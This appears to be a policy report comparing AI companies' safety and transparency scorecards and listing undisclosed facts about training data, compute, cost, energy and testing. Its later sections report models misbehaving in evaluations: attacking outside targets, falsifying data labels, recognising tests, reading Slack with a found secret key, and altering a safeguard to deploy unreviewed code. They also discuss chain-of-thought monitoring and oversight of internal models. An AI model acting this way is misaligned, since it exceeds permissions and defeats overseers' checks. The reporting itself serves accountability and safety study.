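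A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both a behaviour specification and its system prompts, but it publishes only the prompts for its own apps and leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. Meta promises a behaviour specification in its latest safety framework, but the institute found none when it collected its evidence.

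Google DeepMind publishes neither document and still has a B-, while xAI publishes some of its prompts and has a D. The information-sharing grade covers much more than disclosure. Three of its ten indicators record whether a company has signed or endorsed the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Others cover how often the company's leaders talk about catastrophic risk and which AI laws it supports. Google DeepMind gains from having signed the code and filed a detailed report under a G7 scheme. Under the grading scale the experts received, even a company that published everything would have to campaign for stronger safety rules to deserve an A.

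The institute also has a stake in two of the indicators. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other concerns the institute's own statement on superintelligence. Because the experts chose their own weights, outsiders cannot calculate how much either indicator affected a grade.

The evidence behind the grades is more useful for studying disclosure than the grades themselves. The institute sent its survey to all nine companies on 20 April 2026 and published the answers in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI, which had replied to earlier surveys, did not. The questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, use of models inside the company and emergency plans, and companies could skip any they liked. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year. The published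 answers need careful reading, since one printed under OpenAI's name is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also says that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For example, the panel gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, but the company had provided almost nothing to assess.

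### The White House promises of 2023

An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem of silence more directly. It uses evidence up to the end of 2024 to check whether 16 companies kept eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, among them to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Two of the team, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Transparency Index, which uses a similar method.

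Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the White House's own words, and decided what would satisfy each one. For the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, for example, they looked for a document that named such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and the start-up Inflection had published one.

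OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, and the average across all the companies was 53. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

The promises were hard to score because they were vague. The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of their 480 decisions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.51, compared with at least 0.75 for the 2025 Transparency Index. Wang and colleagues also report two different averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from three points for Palantir that appear in their detailed table but not in their text. These points also raise Palantir's total from 37 to 47 per cent.

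A company got a zero whenever the team found no adequate public evidence from the company itself. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that prominently make public promises and advocate transparency should expect the public to judge them on what they disclose. That is a fair reason to count silence against them, but the average of 53 per cent doesn't show that companies kept about half their promises, because a zero may mean either that a company broke a promise or that it didn't publish adequate evidence of keeping it.

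Companies have their best excuse for secrecy when it comes to protecting model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Ten of the 16 companies score zero on weight protection even in the more generous version of the results. Wang and colleagues argue that some disclosure must be possible without giving too much away, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators. Anthropic, for example, stated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats but did not have to explain how it worked.

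The rubric is less consistent about promises that do not apply to a company. The eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Those four points are 13 per cent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Companies that developed few or no models of their own did not get the same allowance for the security of model weights.

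The team decided to credit any constructive step, even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it, so a point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Why Meta's rank changes

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three scorecards and in the Transparency Index. The table shows their results and their ranks among all the companies graded. Two of the scorecards grade Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, instead of the whole company.

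| Scorecard | What earns a high score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosures about a flagship model | 46 points (4th of 13) | 35 (7th) | 41 (5th) | 31 (9th) |
| Framework study, 2025 | Firm and detailed written commitments | 34% (1st of 12) | 33% (2nd) | 20% (5th) | 21% (4th) |
| *AI Safety Index*, July 2026 | Experts' approval of policies, disclosures and conduct | C+ (1st of 9) | C (2nd) | C (3rd) | D+ (4th) |
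| White House study, evidence to end of 2024 | Public evidence of keeping promises | 80% (2nd of 16) | 83% (1st) | 77% (3rd) | 67% (joint 5th) |

Meta ranks between fourth and ninth depending on the scorecard, but much of that variation comes from which other companies were graded. Among the four companies in the table, Meta is last on three scorecards and third on the other. It is ninth in the Transparency Index because IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon and DeepSeek also scored higher. The Future of Life Institute graded only one of those five.

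The framework study is the exception. Meta does relatively well there because its framework describes specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by carrying out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network without human help, and lists the abilities a model would need. It also makes detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Transparency Index gives no points for such plans and scored only what Meta had disclosed about Llama 4.

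In the framework study, Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, but other graders ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker of AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, because it also considers research and model cards. On safety frameworks alone, the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, although it used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the panel was partly grading different documents.

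Meta's conduct explains much of its low overall grade from the Future of Life Institute. The panel marked the company down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a book about it. Neither would affect a score for a safety framework. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but its grade improved only from D to D+.

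IBM is an even clearer example of how the choice of questions affects a score. It leads the Transparency Index but scored only 53 per cent in the White House study, with no points for testing its models for dangers, rewarding outsiders who find flaws or protecting its model weights. The two assessments are about a year apart, so IBM may have improved, but they also cover different things. A business choosing a supplier could use the Transparency Index to judge how much documentation to expect from IBM, but would need other evidence about its security.

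### Whether grading documents rewards good writing

EleutherAI's fear that companies would write to suit the Transparency Index's checklist applies to these scorecards too. A better-written policy can raise a company's score without any change in how it builds or tests a model, and a careful company that writes little will score badly. The objection applies most directly to the framework study, which grades only the framework.

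Stelling and colleagues accept that both errors can happen and that they cannot detect them from outside the company. They reply that their criteria cover practices that a company ought to document publicly. A detailed commitment may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of holding the company accountable. Their first study, in 2024, used all public documents. They later narrowed the scope because large companies publish more, model cards vary in depth, and a research paper may describe something the company has since abandoned. For instance, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown dangers in a 2022 paper, but the team could not tell from the paper whether Anthropic still ran such searches.

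The reply is convincing if the scores are taken as a measure of what outsiders can hold a company to. Written commitments let outsiders see when a company retreats from them. xAI's draft framework set limits on dangerous capabilities, and the final version of August 2025 left them out. Outsiders needed the draft to notice this, and to notice that Grok 4, released the month before the final version, had already exceeded the draft's limits on skills useful for cyberattacks.

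The scores are much weaker as a measure of safety. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, and a badly designed process can pass. A company could define a precise danger threshold, set it too high to catch anything and still score well. Companies can also change the documents quickly. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for the policy it published in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the version that replaced it in February 2026 turned binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause development.

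The institute tries to answer the objection by also grading conduct, using court cases, news reports and the treatment of whistleblowers. This helped in grading Meta, whose written whistleblowing policy is better than its record. It works less well for companies that attract little scrutiny. The institute found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Some experts gave the companies a little credit for this, while others thought there was little to evaluate.

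Wang and colleagues recommend that any company making a public commitment publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what it did about each part and whether it would have done so anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Wang and colleagues praised the page but did not accept it as proof, and gave Anthropic no credit on six of the 30 indicators.

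## What stays undisclosed about data, compute, cost and design

A company's total score does not show which facts the company withholds. The December 2025 Transparency Index is still the best guide to those facts, because the team looked for the same items at all 13 companies. The table below covers what goes into a model and how the developer designed it. Wan and colleagues state some of the counts directly, and the rest follow from the percentages they published for each topic.

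| Item | Companies disclosing it (of 13) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the main licensed data sources | 1 | IBM |
| Size of the training data | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Share of each language in the data | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Share of each subject in the data | 1 | IBM |
| Where to obtain the data | 1 | IBM |
| Model size and general design | 6 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
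| Detailed architecture | 5 | The same six without Writer |
| Training code | 1 | IBM |
| Who provided the computers | 9 | All but Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Type and number of chips | 4 | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Length of the final training run | 3 | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Training compute | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Energy used in training | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Water used in training | 2 | IBM, Writer |
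| Carbon emitted in training | 3 | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | IBM, Writer |

For nine of these 16 items, nobody except IBM and Writer disclosed enough to earn a point.

### Training data

Companies averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they acquire data and 15 per cent for disclosing what the data contains, the lowest result for any topic. A useful answer about acquisition would list every method a company used and name the largest sources for each. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM lists four methods (public datasets, web crawling, licensing and generating data with other models) and names its largest public datasets, such as FineWeb. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it uses "most of these industry methods" and gives some examples. The scorers gave no point for this because a reader can't tell which methods Google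 left out. Google scored four of the 12 points for data acquisition overall, OpenAI scored one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored none.

The press has reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers, but IBM is the only one of the 13 to name its suppliers. They are OntoChem, Webhose, the engineering association IEEE and the data company Scale. Without such a list, a publisher whose articles turn up in a model's answers cannot easily tell whether the developer licensed them from somebody or copied them from the web. IBM says it pays three of the suppliers "a license fee" and that its contract with Webhose forbids it to describe the payment. IBM received the point for this answer, although it disclosed no prices.

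Eight companies score no points for disclosing what their data contains. IBM, by contrast, reports that about 80 per cent of its non-code documents are in English and 0.2 per cent are in Korean, so a business in Seoul can see how little Korean there is and plan its own tests accordingly. Google's whole answer to the same question about Gemini 2.5 was "We do not disclose this." IBM also estimates that 40 per cent of its documents are about finance and business. However, it counted documents before deciding how heavily to use each part of the collection, so these percentages may differ from the mix that the model learned from.

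To find out whether a particular book or test question was in the training data, a researcher needs the data itself or a list of where to get it. IBM publishes a list with links to the public datasets, which anyone can download and search. Most of the datasets that IBM put together itself are not public. Schellman, a firm that audited IBM for a certificate in AI management, is the only independent organisation with direct access to the full collection.

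### Data workers and synthetic data

People write and label some of developers' data, and their work can include reading abusive or violent material. IBM and Writer both received the point for disclosing these workers' pay, location and protections, but neither discloses a wage. IBM stated that it had acquired no new human-made data. One of its licensed suppliers, Scale, pays people to produce such data, but data Scale already had would not count as new.

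Writer earned the point by stating that it did not know its suppliers' labour practices, an answer the rules allow. It did describe the work in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, saying that people labelled financial risks, ranked the model's answers and rewrote doctors' notes in plain language. Google scored zero, although it gave more information about pay than Writer did. It described guidelines it had helped develop, which include paying workers more than the local living wage, but did not say whether the people who worked on Gemini 2.5 earned that much.

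Synthetic data comes from other models, and a new model can pick up their mistakes and habits. A useful disclosure names those models and explains what the developer used their output for. Google named its own Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families. IBM used two models from Mistral, one from Microsoft and two of its own. In a separate answer, IBM said that Granite does not depend on any other model, by which it meant that it trained the weights from scratch. Someone who read only that answer would not learn that Mistral's and Microsoft's models had influenced Granite.

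Writer attributed its synthetic data to an internal model that it did not name, and told the Index team that it had also used public and licensed data. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer announces Palmyra X5 LLM with 1M-token context window* (2025), the company's director of product management said at the model's launch that Writer had trained it entirely on synthetic data. Unless he meant only one stage of training, the two accounts conflict. A customer worried about copyright would need to know which is right.

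### Size, architecture and code

Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on basic information about the model, for which the average was 38 per cent. The main omission is usually the model's size, measured by its number of parameters, or weights. Size affects how much a model costs to run and what hardware it needs. All five companies that release their weights disclose the size, which anyone who downloads the weights could count anyway. Writer is the only company with closed weights that discloses it. Anthropic earned its one point on this topic by disclosing whether Claude 4 derives from another model.

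Even the total size can mislead. Writer gives Palmyra X5 a size of 456 billion parameters, but the model has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters (here about 50 billion) are active for each token. Writer estimated its training compute with a common rule:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
6 × 50 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

An outsider who knew only the total size, 456 billion parameters, and applied the same rule to it would get a figure nine times too high. Google discloses that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mixture of experts but gives neither its total nor its active parameter count.

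Only IBM has released training code, and a company can earn the point for doing so even if the code differs from what it ran. Researchers need code to repeat a training method or look for errors in it. A written description of the training stages and their purpose is a weaker substitute, and only about half of the companies provide one, fewer than in earlier editions.

### Compute

IBM and Writer earned all nine points for compute, which raised the average to 26 per cent. The other 11 companies average 12 per cent, and they earned most of their points for disclosing who provided the computers. Google nearly earned a point for hardware by disclosing that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on "multiple 8,960-chip pods" of its own processors. That is at least 17,920 chips, but the number could be several times higher.

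A useful disclosure would give the compute used for the final training run and for all the experiments that led up to it, and explain how the developer calculated both. Without these figures, outsiders have to make their own estimates to tell how much of a model's improvement came from better techniques and how much from more computing power. IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs for the final run of Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier version than the one the team scored. It measured how much work each chip did in an hour and multiplied this by 832,102 GPU hours.

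IBM and Writer disclosed enough figures to compare, and some are hard to reconcile. Writer reported more than twice IBM's compute but well under half its GPU hours (340,000 against 832,102), so each of Writer's chips would have had to work about five times as fast as IBM's. Better software might explain part of the difference. But IBM used Nvidia's H100 chips throughout, while Writer described its own chips as H100s in one answer and as a mixture of H100s and older A100s in another. There is a smaller discrepancy within IBM's figures. It reported a 120-day run on 768 chips, but its GPU hours would keep that many chips busy for only 45 days. There may have been long pauses, or some of the chips may not have been in use. The Index team still gave both companies full marks.

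### The cost of two small models

IBM and Writer are also the only companies that disclose what their models cost. IBM put the total for Granite 3.0 8B at $10 million, made up of $4 million for processing data, $2 million for experiments with training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer gave its total as "Around 7-8million", with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development.

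By Wan and colleagues' reading, IBM spent 40 per cent of its money on data, 40 per cent on experiments and 20 per cent on the final run, while Writer spent 0 per cent on data, 20 per cent on experiments and 80 per cent on the final run.

The reading of IBM's figures is sound, because IBM priced its computing at $2.25 per GPU hour, and at that rate the 832,102 hours of the final run come to $1.9 million. The reading of Writer's figures is doubtful, because at IBM's price Writer's final run would have cost about $0.8 million, far less than the $6 million for compute. Amazon's launch announcement, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), similarly put the training cost at "just $1 million in GPUs". Writer also told the Index team that the final run took 1.2 × 10²⁴ of the whole project's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 4 per cent. The $6 million therefore probably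 includes many experiments. If the final run cost $1 million, its share of the total was about 13 per cent, which is lower than IBM's share and far below 80 per cent.

But if $0.8 million paid for 4 per cent of the compute, all of it would have cost about $19 million, well over Writer's total. Either Writer paid much less per hour than IBM assumed, or some of its figures are wrong.

The final training run is often a small part of the work. In July 2026 *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use* summarised research by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and Emma Strubell, who tracked the computing behind a family of open-weight models and found that development took 82 per cent of the GPU hours. A company that discloses only its final run could leave out most of the computing it used.

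Both totals also seem to omit large expenses. IBM calculated its costs from GPU hours, which leaves out salaries and licence fees. Writer listed 22 people on its model team but did not say whether the $1.5 million for research and development includes their pay.

These figures are a poor guide to the cost of the largest models. The Index team's sample of a good answer describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 88 times the size of IBM's. Multiplying IBM's $1.9 million by 88 gives about $165 million for the final run, but the other costs need not grow at the same rate. A developer has to clean a web page only once, however large the model it then trains. But a large developer may run far more post-training, employ many more people and sign bigger licensing deals. It may also own its chips, so a market rental price would not reflect what it pays. The split between data, experiments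 and final run could therefore be quite different, and outsiders have no disclosed example to check. The models that probably took the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it. Investors cannot tell from public figures whether such a model is likely to earn back its cost.

### Energy, water and carbon

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental effects of training. A full disclosure would include the energy used for experiments as well as the final run, and the data centre's location, water use and electricity supply. IBM and Writer gave figures for the final run and showed how they calculated them.

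| | IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | Writer, Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 832,102 | 340,000 |
| Power per chip, with data-centre overhead | 0.91 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Energy | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Water per kWh | 2.83 litres | 0.2 litres |
| Water | 2.1 million litres | 0.03 million litres |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 295 tonnes | 55 tonnes |

IBM's water figure is about 75 times Writer's, although IBM used only about five times as much energy. The rest of the gap comes from how much water each company counted per kilowatt-hour. IBM used a measurement from its own data centre, while Writer used a general figure from published research and warned that its result was a lower bound. At IBM's rate, Writer's training would have used 0.4 million litres of water. The two totals would be misleading without the methods used to calculate them.

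Meta disclosed only carbon emissions, and gave two figures for the same Llama 4 training run. The "location-based" figure, 1,999 tonnes, reflects the electricity grids where the computers ran. The "market-based" figure, zero, takes account of the clean energy that Meta buys to match its consumption.

Google gave no energy, water or carbon figure for training Gemini 2.5. It disclosed that its data centres and offices consumed 6.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, but outsiders can't work out how much of this went to any one model.

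### Energy per query

Some companies have instead published figures for using a model. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water (about a third of a millilitre). He did not explain how OpenAI arrived at these numbers.

Google published a much fuller analysis that August. It estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. The AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of the energy, ordinary processors and memory for 24 per cent, and spare capacity and the data centre itself for the rest. Mytton notes that Google did not precisely define a prompt. Axios' *Google shares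 how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that the analysis also left out images, video and training. The carbon figure is market-based, and the location-based emission factor is almost four times higher, according to the news site The Decoder.

In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The figure combines training and use, which Willison found frustrating because people often ask how the two compare.

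Energy use per query gives a total only if the company also discloses how many queries it handles. RTInsights' *AI Prompts are Real-Time Energy Pits* multiplies Google's 0.24 watt-hours by an estimated 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day and gets 600 megawatt-hours a day, about four-fifths of the energy IBM reported for the entire final training run of Granite 3.0 8B. But this applies Google's figure to another company's product, and the number of requests is itself an estimate. Google's user count, 750 million for the Gemini app according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*, doesn't help much either, because one person may send a single prompt a month and another hundreds a day.

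The same gap makes improvements hard to interpret. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Total energy for text prompts would still have risen if people sent more than 33 times as many, or if a growing share were unusually demanding.

Google's use of a median is also a problem because calculating total energy use requires the average. A 2026 Microsoft Research study, summarised in IntuitionLabs' *AI inference energy*, estimated 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and 3.91 for a long answer with extended reasoning. Suppose nine queries in ten are typical and one is long. The median is still 0.31, but the average is (0.9 × 0.31) + (0.1 × 3.91) ≈ 0.67 watt-hours. Multiplying the median by the number of queries would miss more than half of the energy.

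Agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, widen this gap. In January 2026 Willison shared a heavy user's estimate that his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was equivalent to about 4,400 typical queries a day.

### What has changed since the Index

There is little sign that disclosure about energy improved in 2026. Brainpool's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, a consultancy's mid-year review, found no official energy figure per query for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. It also found that Anthropic had published nothing about its energy use or the size of its models. Google's environmental report that summer included company-wide data and, as The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* describes, repeated the figure of a 33-fold improvement per prompt. At the end of October, Adolf's *Your Laptop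 Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) still used Altman's and Google's figures from 2025, although OpenAI and Google had since released several new models.

Researchers have begun to estimate some of what developers leave undisclosed. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group began publishing estimates for closed models on its *CLEER Dashboard*, based on tests of open models that perform similarly.

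Disclosure has changed most clearly for training data, where EU law now requires a public summary like the one xAI filed for Grok 4.5. The summary form does not cover compute, energy or cost.

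## What stays undisclosed about testing, internal use and effects

Developers publish test scores much more readily than information about data or compute. Of the 13 companies in the December 2025 Transparency Index, only Midjourney published no results on what its flagship model can do. Most of the others left out details a reader needs to interpret the results. Far fewer companies published results on their flagship model's dangers. The table below is based on the results Wan and colleagues published for flagship models as of May 2025.

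| Item | Companies disclosing it (of 13) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results at release | 12 | All but Midjourney |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | – |
| List of risks considered | 9 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
| Risk results at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
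| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 | IBM |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| List of safeguards added in post-training | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Measured effect of the safeguards | 3 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
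| Code and prompts to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 | – |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |

### What a capability score leaves open

Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI each earned one of the four capabilities points, for publishing their results. AI21 Labs and IBM also released their code and prompts. Small differences in how a company runs a test can change the score considerably, so if two companies publish only their scores, a reader can't tell whether the model with the higher score is better.

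Results from a risk test can be misleading if they are reported without the instructions given to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it went beyond the task and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

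Missing code also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, but anyone who read the model's card before then saw the wrong figures.

No company in the Index disclosed train-test overlap, the share of test questions that were also in the model's training data. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 200 of the questions were in its training data. If it got all 200 right from memory, it answered 600 of the other 800 correctly, or 75 per cent. If 500 were in the training data and it got all of those right from memory, it answered 300 of the other 500 correctly, or 60 per cent. The published score is 80 per cent in both cases, but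 a business that plans to ask the model unfamiliar questions needs to know its score on the questions that weren't in the training data.

### Risk tests and safeguards

Only four companies published risk results when they released their models. DeepSeek, Google and Meta earned one of the five points for risks because they listed the dangers they had considered, and Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Readers can't tell from such a list whether the company tested for those dangers or what it found. Seven companies disclosed the level of risk that would lead them to add checks or hold back a model, so at least three of them published no results at release to compare with that level.

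Only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. Its scores, where higher is better, range from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, but they are for the earlier Granite 3.0. Few companies publish comparable results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

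The Index gives points for capability and risk results only if they are published with the model. Google, which published its report and model card for Gemini 2.5 late, earned the point for capability results but not the one for risk results. A business that adopted the model early could judge how useful it was, but had much less evidence about how dangerous it was. Llama 4 has no technical report. A late one would have been of limited help, because Meta can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

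Eight companies list the safeguards they added in post-training, but only three publish a measurement of how well the safeguards work. Without that measurement, a reader can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. If a company hasn't explained which danger a safeguard is meant to address, outside testers also can't check whether it does so.

A useful way to measure a safeguard's effect is to run the same test with and without it. OpenAI did this for its policy on when agents should ask for the user's approval. It had each model work in realistic workplace software and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. The policy cut the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and data leaks rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent, though that rise may be noise. A description of the policy would not have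 revealed how much its effect differed between the two models.

Even complete results may not carry over to real use, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those affected by train-test overlap, where a model has seen the test in training.

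### Models at work inside the company

The Index scores a company's released flagship model, so it does not cover models that only the company's own staff can use. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it carries out tasks that shape the company's AI research or infrastructure, such as writing research code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Earlier definitions covered only systems that nobody outside the company could use, so they left out public models that also help to build their successors. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the next model's training data.

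Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions, in four categories, for developers to answer. The table gives examples, with the main benefits and risks the researchers see in disclosure.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; differences from public models; share of internal computing | Outsiders can see how fast internal progress is | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response |
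| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Competitors learn about workflows; little human oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can judge whether the safeguards match the danger, and may spot weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
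| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages these models responsibly | Companies may avoid examining themselves, or excuse poor practice by pointing to a worse competitor |

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers in confidence. A company could also delay publication, for instance by telling auditors immediately that an internal model belongs to a new family and telling the public later. These measures protect trade secrets better than reputations, because a company with weak safeguards would still have to reveal them to the regulator. Charnock and colleagues accept that some companies will resist for that reason.

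They would start with four of the 15 questions, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

They want answers every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. System cards are poorly suited to this schedule because companies publish them when they release models, while internal use continues between releases.

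Developers have partly answered some of these questions. Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems before making it widely available to staff, and that staff became four times as productive with it on average. Before releasing the model, it also published benchmark results, including some that showed a large jump in cyber skills. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

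OpenAI gives a fuller account in the internal deployment section of the Astra system card. The company tightened its controls after its agents took unsanctioned actions involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It now encrypts Astra's saved versions and monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, with alerts to staff who can stop the work. New models must also pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use.

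Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports how Astra behaved in simulations of the final step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. These examples give outsiders a much clearer idea of what can go wrong than a general description of internal use would.

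The card covers safeguards and worrying behaviours well. But in the section on internal deployment, OpenAI does not disclose what share of changes to the training pipeline a human reviews, how long agents work unsupervised or how many employees have access. The section also does not compare Astra with any more capable model OpenAI may have internally.

All these disclosures come from the developers, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the danger without outsiders being able to tell. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a false statement would remain on the record. But this deters a company only if someone may later be able to check the statement, and outsiders can't test an internal model as they can a public one. In early 2026, however, four companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models.

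### Whether a model's reasoning stays readable

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A monitoring system, often another model, can read this text and alert staff if the first model seems to be planning something harmful. OpenAI believes such monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity if it had been running. This monitoring depends on models continuing to reason in text that is readable and accurate, and developers hold most of the evidence about whether they still do.

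*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators that developers should report, one for each condition that monitoring depends on. It checks how far Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed each indicator as of mid-October 2026, and gives all three companies the same marks.

| Indicator | Condition | What a developer would disclose | Result for all three |
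|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | People can read the reasoning | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects how the model reached its answer | Results of several tests, before and after post-training | Partial |
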